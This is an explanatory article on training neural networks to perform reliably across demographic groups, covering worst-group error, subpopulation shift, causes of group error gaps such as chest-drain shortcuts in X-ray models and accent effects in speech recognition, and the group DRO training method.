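# Training neural networks that stay reliable across demographic groups: methods, trade-offs and transfer to unseen groups

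## Groups, average error and worst-group error

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets using examples with known answers. Such networks read chest X-rays, filter online comments and match faces. Developers usually judge them by the share of cases they get right in a test set. A network can do well on this measure and still fail often for people who are rare in the training data or differ from the majority in it. Researchers working on reliability across demographic groups study how these failures arise and how far changes in training can remove them.

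The failures occur in systems already in use. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the face-search software that police run on the Police National Database. The rate of false identification was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects (Quinn, *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*). The Home Office, which commissioned the test, says every police force uses the software. Differences between groups also persist in the latest face recognition results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even though the leading products have changed (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

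### What training minimises

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is. The loss, written ℓ, is a number close to zero when the network gives the correct answer a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Write θ for the parameters, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the input and correct label of the i-th of n examples. Average-loss training then looks for

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

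Training a network to minimise its average loss over the training examples is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), where "risk" means expected loss. Every example has the same weight, so a group that supplies 1% of the examples gets 1% of the total weight, however serious the consequences of an error are for its members.

A group here means a set of people, or of examples about them, that share one or more attributes, such as sex, age, race or country. Researchers often define groups by combining an attribute with the correct label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and divided the pictures into four groups by hair colour and gender. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. An example's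 group label is the record of which group it belongs to.

The risk of group g is the expected loss on examples from that group alone:

$$R_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))],$$

where P_g is the distribution of examples within the group. If group g makes up a share π_g of the population, the overall risk is a weighted sum, and the worst-group risk is the largest term before weighting:

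$$R(\theta)=\sum_g \pi_g R_g(\theta), \qquad R_{\text{worst}}(\theta)=\max_g R_g(\theta).$$

Worst-group accuracy is a network's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. On CelebA, the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to minimize average loss classified 94.8% of new images correctly overall and 41.1% in its worst group.

Newer models still have a gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, tested TabPFN, a large pretrained network for tabular data, on five standard datasets. Its accuracy averaged 73.75% over the groups and 47.94% on the worst group. All the tasks were binary, so accuracy on the worst group was slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. This is probably due in part to how the groups are defined. Each group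 combines an attribute, such as sex, with a correct label, so a model that seldom predicts the rarer label will do badly on some group even if its error rates are the same for men and women.

### When the proportions change

Take a model that errs on 4% of cases in a majority group and 24% in a minority group. If the majority makes up 90% of the population, the average error is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 24% = 6%.

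Now move the same model, unaltered, to a city where the two groups are equally common:

0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 24% = 14%.

The model is no worse for any group than before, but more of the population now belongs to the group for which its error was always higher. Kim and colleagues show that, for two groups, the change in average risk equals the change in the minority's share times the gap between the group risks, here 0.4 × 20 points = 8 points. With more groups, the change is at most the total share of the population that shifts from some groups to others times the gap between the highest and lowest group risk.

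A change of this kind between training and use is called a subpopulation shift. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) states the underlying assumption that the distribution of data within each group stays the same and only the groups' proportions change. Its example is a health risk model trained on data from academic medical centres, where a minority group makes up 10% of the training data but 30% of the region where doctors will use the model. With the error rates above, the model's average error would rise from 6% to 10%. Some authors use the term more broadly. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes attributes with no training examples, a case that is clearer under its own name, an unseen group.

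The overall risk is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the highest group risk, whatever the mix of groups. Worst-group error is therefore an upper bound on the error in any population made up of the same groups. Sagawa and colleagues use this fact to prepare for unknown group proportions by minimising the worst group's loss.

Whether worst-group error is the right target depends partly on what the developer knows. Asiaee and Aryan would aim for low average error on the local mixture of groups when its proportions are known, for example from a census, and for low worst-group error when they are uncertain. *ProME* (2026), a paper on training without group labels, takes the stricter view that the weakest group decides whether a model is usable at all. The disagreement is partly ethical. A hospital can use a census to estimate how many minority patients to expect, but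 a 24% error rate is no less harmful to each of those patients if there are few of them.

Adjusted accuracy, a compromise between average and worst-group accuracy, is accuracy on a test set in which all groups have equal weight. In the example it is 86%. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that it tends to rise with worst-group accuracy, and its smoothness makes it easier to analyse. It can still be much higher than worst-group accuracy. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, where two majority groups each made up 45% of the training data and two minority groups each made up 5%, TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across the four groups but was about 31% on the worst.

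### Missed cases, false alarms and ranking

An error rate counts false positives and false negatives together, although their consequences can be very different. Suppose the model screens 1,000 people for a disease. The group shares and error rates are the same as in the example, and one in five people in each group has the disease.

| Group | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared | Error rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
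|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (900) | 162 | 18 | 18 | 702 | 4% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Minority (100) | 12 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 24% | 40% | 20% |
| Everyone (1,000) | 174 | 26 | 34 | 766 | 6% | 13% | 4.3% |

The false negative rate is the share of ill people whom the model misses, which is 10% in the majority group (18 of 180) and 40% in the minority group (8 of 20). The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the model flags as ill, which is 2.5% in the majority (18 of 720) and 20% in the minority (16 of 80). Which error matters more depends on the use, since missed cases may be the greater concern in cancer screening and false alarms may be in police searches.

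Both rates depend on a threshold. The network gives each person a score, and the user decides how high it must be to flag them. Lowering the threshold flags more ill people but also more healthy ones. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. If two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.6 and three healthy people score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the ill patient has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

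AUC can miss a difference that matters in the clinic. If a model scored every minority patient 0.2 too low, the ranking within that group would stay the same, and so would the group's AUC. But if the same threshold applied to all patients, more ill patients in that group would go undiagnosed. Calibration, the match between scores and real frequencies, is a separate property.

### Measuring the gap

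A fairness gap is the difference between groups in some stated error rate. The commonest formula takes the extremes,

$$\text{gap} = \max_k Y_k - \min_k Y_k,$$

where Y_k is the chosen rate in group k. In the screening table the gap is 20 points for overall error, 30 for missed cases and 17.5 for false alarms, so a gap means little until one knows which rate it refers to. The formula matters as well. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, list several others in use, among them the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. For the police face search the difference between Black and white subjects is about 5.5 points, which sounds modest, while the ratio is more than 130 to 1.

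Small groups tend to make gaps look larger than they are, because chance variation in each group's measured rate adds to the apparent spread. Lum and colleagues prove that, for this reason, several standard gap measures overstate the true difference on average. If the true error rate is 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a group of 50 people and about 0.4 for a group of 5,000. Some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 members in Adult, a census dataset widely used in fairness research. When Lum and colleagues corrected for noise there, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer were. Measured worst-group accuracy is also usually too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy figures.

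### Three properties called robustness

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* sorts the meanings of "robustness" into eight concepts, and Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, list more than a dozen. For demographic groups, three meanings need to be distinguished.

The worked example concerns group robustness, which is robustness to changes in group proportions. The group error rates stay at 4% and 24%, while the proportion of inputs from each group varies.

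Robustness to changed data within a group is a stronger requirement. For example, a hospital may buy a different scanner, or its minority patients may be older than those in the training data. The risk within each group can then change, so the worst-group error measured earlier is no longer an upper limit. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) shows that group robustness may give little protection against such changes. Its experiment altered the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. Another method, PDE, had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but PDE's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the alteration.

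Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that somebody has altered deliberately, for instance an image with small changes computed to produce a wrong answer.

Training methods for demographic groups aim mainly at robustness to changes in the groups' proportions. When a network is used in new hospitals or countries, the data within groups changes too. Robustness to deliberate manipulation matters mainly because the training may change it as a side effect. Changes in proportions and changes within groups are hard to separate in practice. In *WILDS*, a collection of test problems from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) report a network that identified land use from satellite pictures with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Both regions were in the training data, but the test pictures also came from later years, so Africa's small share of the data may not be the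 only cause of its low accuracy. Detecting the effect of time requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source or period, rather than an in-distribution test, which uses held-out data from the training source.

### Equal error or the lowest worst error

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, observe that fairness and robustness researchers both aim, often implicitly, for performance that varies little between groups and is good on the worst-performing group. The model that best meets one of these goals may not be the best for the other. For example, a developer might have three models to choose from.

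| Model | Majority error | Minority error | Average at 90/10 | Average at 50/50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 24% | 6% | 14% | 20 points |
| B | 6% | 16% | 7% | 11% | 10 points |
| C | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 0 points |

A has the lowest average error on the original population. A developer who wants equal error must choose C, although C is no better than B for the minority and far worse for the majority. Closing a gap this way is called levelling down.

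Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, make the general case against equal error as a target. Their alternative, minimax fairness, minimises the error of the worst-off group. If an equal-error model has error e in every group, a minimax model's worst-group error is at most e, so its error is at most e in every group. B and C tie on this criterion because their worst groups both have 16% error. Diana and colleagues break such ties by overall error, which favours B. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) goes on to minimise the error of the second-worst group, then the third, and so on.

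The majority group does two points worse under B than under A. If A has the lowest average risk attainable in the population, any change in the group risks must make at least one group worse off. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives a short proof. A model at least as good as A for every group and better for one would have a lower average risk, which contradicts the premise. But real training minimises loss on a finite sample, so the proof does not rule out methods that help one group without harming another.

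Equal error across groups is a doubtful standard even for diagnosing unfairness. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates in groups whose data differ, for example because unequal living conditions have made one group's health worse. A gap may therefore reflect harder cases in one group rather than a fault in the model. When data are unrepresentative, error rates may also look similar in testing but differ in the population the model will serve. Pfohl and colleagues want evaluators to state their assumptions about what causes the differences, and to compare similar cases across groups, before they interpret a gap as unfairness.

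Anyone training a network for a mixed population therefore faces three questions. Why does the same training produce 4% error for one group and 24% for another? Which changes to the training reduce the higher error, and how much do they worsen results for other people? Does the improvement hold in a new hospital, in a new country, or for a group with no examples in the training data?

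## How demographic differences in the data become errors

Average-loss training weights every example equally, whatever its group, so if the trained network is wrong about 4% of one group and 24% of another, the difference comes from the data and what the network learned from them. Researchers have traced or attributed such gaps to five causes: too few examples of a group, a spurious correlation that affects one group more than another, an outcome that is more common in one group, a condition that looks or sounds different across groups, and labels that are wrong more often for some people. Several causes can operate at once, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, doubling the number of X-rays of women will not correct wrong diagnoses in women's records.

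### Too few examples

A network's error on a group usually falls as the group's training examples increase, steeply at first and then slowly. An illustrative curve is

$$\text{error}(n) = 0.02 + \frac{3}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where n is the number of training examples from the group. With 10,000 examples the error is 5%, and with 400 it is 17%. The 2% is a floor that remains however much data the developer collects. The rest shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Another 10,000 examples would bring the larger group from 5% to about 4.1%, and the smaller one from 17% to about 4.9%.

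The curve describes each group as if the network learned it separately, but examples from one group also help with others. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues measured both effects in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases from X-rays and varied the share of women in the training images from none to all, while keeping the number of images of each disease equal for the two sexes. Networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the minority sex, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data.

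Yet balanced training did about as well for women as training on women alone, although it used half as many images of women. The images of men apparently made up for the missing images of women, up to a point. The results were similar across three network designs and two datasets.

A minority group that makes up a quarter of the training data is large for this field. Yang and colleagues used a version of CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, in which the smallest group had 506 of the 167,093 training images (0.3%).

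### Four kinds of shift

Scarcity is one of four basic shifts that Yang and colleagues distinguish. They treat an input x as a combination of core features, which carry the information about the label, and attributes a, such as a patient's sex or the background of a photograph. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability that the input has label y into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core term}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute term}}\cdot\underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class term}}.$$

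The core term is how much more common the core features are among examples with label y than among all examples. The attribute term is the same comparison for the attributes, restricted to examples with the same core features. If an attribute has no connection with the label, the attribute term is 1 and has no effect. The class term is the share of all examples that have label y.

A made-up example shows how the terms combine. A pneumothorax is a lung collapsed by air that has escaped into the space around it, and the standard treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Suppose 10% of the patients in the training data have a pneumothorax, and a faint line appears on the X-rays of 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. The line then appears in 15% of all patients, so the core term is 0.60/0.15 = 4, and the line alone raises the probability of a pneumothorax from 10% to 40%.

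Suppose that half of the patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, compared with 5% of the others. Among patients with the line, 23% then have a drain (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%). If a patient with the line also has a drain, the attribute term is 0.50/0.23, or about 2.2, and the probability rises to 87%. If the patient has no drain, the term is 0.50/0.77, or about 0.65, and the probability falls to 26%. Both figures are correct for the training data. But a doctor looking for untreated cases will be examining patients without drains, and the network will underestimate the danger in all of them.

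Each of the four shifts changes one of these terms between training and use, or leaves the network without the data to learn it. The table's last column names a dataset for which Yang and colleagues list only that shift.

| Shift | Training data | Expected effect | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute is much commoner with one label, but not in use | Too much confidence in that label when the attribute is present | MetaShift (photographs of cats and dogs) |
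| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are much rarer than others | Less confidence for the rare ones | MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are much rarer than others | A preference for the common labels | MIMICNotes (predicting death from clinical notes) |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attributes do not occur at all | The network has to rely on core features | Living17 (photographs) |

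Real datasets often combine them. CXRMultisite, another set of chest X-rays, has the first three, with 88.5% of its training images in the largest group and 0.2% in the smallest. Attribute generalisation concerns groups that are absent from the training data.

A group's rarity does harm because the network has few examples from which to learn the probabilities for that group, as in the square-root curve. Rarity alone does not change the attribute term. If a group makes up 1% of the patients with given core features, whatever their diagnosis, the top and bottom of the fraction are both 1%, so the term is 1. A network that had learned the exact probabilities would be no less confident about a rare group.

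Yang and colleagues also assume that the core features mean the same thing in training and in use, and that the labels are right. The four shifts therefore leave out two of the five causes: differences in how a condition looks and errors in the labels.

### Different rates of the outcome

Class imbalance means that some labels are more common than others in the whole dataset. A label can also be more common in one group than in another. This difference appears in the formula's attribute term, because group membership then gives information about the label.

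For *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) drew a training set from PadChest, a collection of X-rays from a hospital in Alicante. In this set, 10.2% of the images of women and 7.8% of the images of men are labelled with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. If an X-ray shows signs that are ten times as common in people with the condition as in people without it, the probability of cardiomegaly is about 53% for a woman and about 46% for a man. A hospital that follows up everyone above 50% would follow up the woman but not the man, although their X-rays show the same signs. Over many patients, a network that can tell men from women will tend to miss more of the men who are ill and raise more false alarms about healthy women.

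This may not be a fault. If the condition really is more common among the women the hospital will X-ray, both probabilities are right, and ignoring sex would make them less accurate. But the difference may instead reflect which patients doctors happened to refer in Alicante between 2009 and 2017. In that case, the correlation is spurious and could mislead the network at another hospital. Researchers can't tell which explanation is correct from the training data alone.

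### Chest drains and the sex gap in X-ray diagnosis

The best-documented example of a hidden cause began with experiments by Larrazabal and colleagues, in which networks recognised some diseases better in men and others better in women. Some of these differences persisted when the training data contained equal numbers of men and women.

Anatomy may explain some of the performance gap between men and women, because breast tissue casts a shadow on the X-ray and can leave the lung behind it underexposed. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested this on chest X-rays from CheXpert and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used one image per patient, trained networks on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female, and repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data. For pneumothorax in the NIH images, the networks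 did better on men even when trained only on women, whereas in CheXpert they did better on women.

A purely anatomical cause should produce a gap in the same direction in both collections. Weng and colleagues also cut off the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. They then trained models on each collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only in tests on the NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on. The cause therefore seemed to lie in the NIH images, but Weng and colleagues could not identify it.

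Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found a likely answer by looking at the network's errors before looking at sex. They clustered the X-rays by the network's representation, the internal features it uses to make its prediction, and compared the clusters where it performed best and worst. These clusters differed in how many patients had chest drains, which are used to treat pneumothorax. In both collections and for both sexes, the network gave a higher probability of pneumothorax to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had the condition, so it had learned to recognise the treatment as well as the disease.

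Drains could produce a sex gap because they were not equally common in men and women. Olesen and colleagues used drain labels that radiologists and non-experts had added to some of the images.

| Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

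These figures fit the change of direction. In the NIH images, a larger share of ill men than ill women had a drain, which made men easier to diagnose. In CheXpert, drains were equally common among ill men and ill women, but more common among men without a pneumothorax than among women without one, which made false positives more likely for men. A program that looked only for a drain would have an AUC of about 0.64 for men in CheXpert and 0.68 for women, without using the patient's sex.

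Olesen and colleagues then tested the network on CheXpert twice. With drains at their natural frequency, its AUC differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). When the researchers equalised the share of men and women with drains, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains caused most of the gap, though the clusters also differed in which other illnesses patients had, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that no difference remained. Balancing the test images did not change the network, which still relied on drains, so it didn't improve the diagnosis of untreated patients.

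The evidence on ECG wires, the cables of a heart monitor, is weaker. Olesen and colleagues repeated the analysis for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. Among patients with the condition, wires were visible in 99% of the sampled images in the cluster where the network performed best and 50% in the cluster where it performed worst. Among patients without it, the figures were 10% and 95% respectively. The network evidently took wires as a sign of disease. But Olesen and colleagues labelled these images themselves, as non-experts. They give no separate rates for men and women, and say only that wires may explain the sex gap in atelectasis.

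The mechanism is not specific to X-rays. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) constructed training data for experiments modelled on this case, with a spurious correlation that held for 95% of one group and 80% of another. A network that relied only on this correlation would be right 95% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second, and both accuracies would fall if the correlation disappeared.

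More recent medical models have the same problem. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports gaps between groups of patients in models that learn from images together with text, and every model it tested recognised pneumothorax better in images with drains. Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of one of these models, MedCLIP. On the NIH images, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and there was no notable difference between men and women. An earlier network trained on the NIH images had scored 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

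The smaller difference is encouraging, but it may be partly an artefact of labelling errors. A program had supplied the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, they found drains in three that were labelled as having none. Such errors mix images with and without drains, which makes a real difference look smaller.

### Conditions that look or sound different

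The same illness can be harder to see in one group than in another, even for an expert. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of breast density, which varies between groups of women and can make cancer harder to detect. Such a difference can raise the learning curve's 2% floor, leaving a gap that more examples would not close. It changes the core term, because the features that reveal the disease in one group are weaker or different in another.

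Sometimes the signs of a disease differ between groups rather than being fainter in one. Women's symptoms of a heart attack can differ from men's, and *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* links doctors' underdiagnosis of women to a long period in which medical research mostly studied men. More data on women would help here, since the signs exist for the network to learn. But networks don't always perform worse for the group that medical research neglected. In that study, the network detected Alzheimer's disease from brain scans better in women than in men.

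The chest X-ray case is a reason to test such explanations before accepting them. Removing breast shadows from the images left the gap in place, even though the shadows were a plausible cause and radiologists find them a nuisance.

Speech offers clearer evidence, because linguists can measure how pronunciation differs. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran recordings of African American, Caucasian American, ChicanX and Yakama speakers from the Pacific Northwest through four commercial speech recognition systems and compared the errors with eleven features of pronunciation. Errors varied with differences in vowels, including whether a speaker pronounces "cot" and "caught" alike, as many people in the region do. The effects were strongest for African American speakers in all four systems. Vocabulary and grammar mattered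 less than pronunciation.

*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of British accents, shows that the way a network is run can matter as much as its training data. It tested speech recognisers for financial voice assistants under six acoustic conditions and measured their word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. When the model Qwen3-ASR-1.7B processed complete recordings, its error rate was between 10.2% and 11.8% for all four accent groups, and 11.4% for Scottish speakers. When it processed the speech in chunks, its error rate rose to 22.2% for Scottish speakers but was about 13% for the other groups. This was the widest spread of any model in the comparison.

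Both results came from a model of the same name and size, so a shortage of Scottish speech in training can't be the whole explanation. The model may need more context to recognise Scottish speech, and chunks contain less of it. Whatever the reason, an assistant that has to respond quickly could have a large accent gap even if its developer found almost none when testing on complete recordings.

Not every speech task has such gaps. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) asked nine models spoken questions and found them fairly insensitive to the demographic factor it varied, the speaker's gender. The language of the question and the order of the answer options mattered far more. This is compatible with the transcription results, since a model can mishear a word and still choose the right answer.

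### Labels that are wrong more often for some people

Training teaches a network to reproduce the recorded labels, even when they are wrong. If doctors overlook a disease more often in women than in men, some women who have it are labeled healthy, and the network learns to label similar women healthy too.

Labels in large medical datasets can also be wrong because programs often derive them from the text of radiologists' reports. Weng and colleagues describe a common failure in which a report of no change from the previous X-ray could enter the data as "no finding", even if the previous X-ray had shown disease. Patients with many scans are the most exposed to this mistake, and some in the NIH collection had up to 184. Patients with long illnesses could therefore have less accurate labels than patients who were scanned only once.

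To see whether this mattered, Weng and colleagues compared two ways of choosing one image per patient: at random, or with a preference for images with a disease label. Preferring images with a disease label consistently improved the test results in both collections, especially in the NIH images. They take this as a sign that many "no finding" labels are wrong. This evidence is indirect because nobody re-read the X-rays, and it does not show that the labels are worse for one sex than for the other.

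Wrong labels also distort the measurement of a gap. Suppose a network is right about the true condition of 95% of people in each of two groups. The labels of one group are all correct, while 10% of the other group's labels are wrong at random. Measured against those labels, the network's accuracy is 95% in the first group and 86% in the second, even though it is equally accurate for both. Systematic label errors can instead raise measured accuracy. If doctors missed certain cases and the network has learned to miss the same ones, its mistakes match the labels and count as correct. A developer who suspects either problem needs a test set with better labels, such as new readings by several radiologists or the results of a more reliable examination.

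### Face analysis since Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender. Larrazabal and colleagues report that the programs made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Alloula and colleagues cite the study as a case in which looking at one attribute at a time can hide a disparity. A program may do tolerably well on women overall and on darker-skinned people overall because better results for lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men raise the two averages.

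The 2018 programs are now outdated, and later tests have mostly concerned a different task, matching a face to an identity. Singal reports American results from September 2026 that show gaps between groups on this task too. The British police face search, which had far higher rates of false identification for Asian and Black subjects, used version 5.5 of a Cognitec product (NPL, 2025). The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) followed international standards for biometric testing and used a dataset that the Metropolitan Police had assembled to study differences between groups.

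That software was not the latest version, which was 5.9 according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias, so an update might have narrowed the gap.

Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the large differences in false identifications arose at a lower accuracy setting. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully pressed to keep a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A search covers more than 19 million custody photographs, so a looser setting returns additional names, many of which will belong to innocent people. The published rates show which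 groups are falsely identified most often, but not which of the five causes made the network worse at telling Black and Asian faces apart.

The Home Office has since chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national matching service, and the laboratory has tested that algorithm too. The department told Eastern Eye that the replacement has "no statistically significant bias". This is more reassuring if the test included many people from each group, because a small sample can fail to reveal even a large difference.

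## Training for the group with the highest loss

Training that minimises average loss leaves a small group with a high error whenever that lowers the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, so better results for a majority that the network already serves well do not count towards the objective. Researchers had used the idea for changes in labels and in data sources before Sagawa and colleagues made it work in 2019 for networks large enough to memorise their training data.

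### From unknown proportions to a single group

The method starts from uncertainty about whom the network will serve. The developer lists the populations it might meet and trains it for the worst of them. If the list contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, the worst one may be a population that could never occur, and the network becomes needlessly pessimistic. Sagawa and colleagues list only mixtures of the training groups. With q_g as the share of group g in the mixture, the training problem is

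$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

There are infinitely many mixtures, but the inner maximum has a simple answer. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and a mixture made up entirely of the worst group reaches that term. Therefore

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta) = \max_g R_g(\theta).$$

For the model with error rates of 4% and 24%, the worst mixture consists entirely of the minority, and its error is 24%.

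*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026), which adapts group DRO to training under privacy constraints, relies on the same argument. Training for the group with the highest loss therefore prepares a network for any mixture of the training groups, but not for a group absent from the training data.

Training requires a group label for every example, but the label is not an input to the network, so a hospital can use the trained network without entering a patient's group.

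### The algorithm

The simplest procedure would be to find the group with the highest loss at every step and train only on that group. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable under some settings. Theirs shifts attention gradually. It keeps a weight q_g for each group, starts with equal weights, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and then an example from that group.
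2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

In practice, training programs process examples in batches. If a batch contains every group and L_g is the average loss of group g in it, the update is

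$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_{h}\, e^{\eta_q L_{h}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta),$$

where ∇L_g is the gradient, the direction in which the group's loss rises fastest, and η_θ is the step size for the parameters.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size η_q is 0.5. Multiplying the weights by the exponential factors, e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 and e^0.5 ≈ 1.649, gives 0.553 and 0.824. These sum to 1.377, so the new weights are about 0.40 and 0.60. In the next gradient step, the second group's average loss has about 1.5 times the weight of the first's, however few examples the second group has.

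The effect accumulates. If the losses stayed at 0.2 and 1.0, the second group's weight would be 0.69 after two updates and 0.98 after ten. Normally the second group's loss falls as the network learns from that group, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. If the second group's loss cannot fall, the algorithm keeps shifting weight to it from the other group.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no separate valleys). The bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps, and it grows slightly faster than the number of groups. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao and Li (2026) prove that their algorithm gets within a constant factor of the best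 solution in one non-convex case, a single artificial neuron, even when some labels are arbitrarily wrong. The evidence for large networks is experimental. The time for a pass through the data differs by less than 5% from that of ordinary training.

### Why the method needs regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which an attribute is spuriously correlated with the label. In CelebA, the dataset of celebrity photographs, blond men are the smallest group. They made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, with 95% of the training set's waterbirds over water and 95% of its landbirds over land. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so a network can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. The smallest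 group is pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first.

The image experiments used ResNet50, a standard image network, and the text experiments used BERT, a language model, both pretrained on other data. The networks were first trained until they fit the training data almost perfectly. With average-loss training, worst-group accuracy was at least 99.9% on the training examples but only 41% to 66% on new examples. Group DRO gave about the same results.

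This failure follows from the objective. When the loss on every training example is close to zero, every group's loss is close to zero too, so a network that minimises the average also minimises the maximum. In the algorithm, the factor exp(η_q × loss) that updates each group weight is then close to 1, so the group weights barely change, and the gradients they multiply are close to zero. The training loss therefore did not indicate how often the network would be wrong on new examples from the worst group.

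The solution was to stop the network from fitting every training example. One way is a weight penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss to discourage large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from 0.0001, the usual value for ResNet50, to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The network then had to get some training examples wrong, and which ones depended on the training objective. On CelebA, it correctly classified 40.4% of the worst group's training images when trained on average loss and 93.4% when trained with group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the difference between training and test results, so group DRO kept most of this advantage on new images. Stopping training early, after one pass through the images or three through the sentences, had a similar effect.

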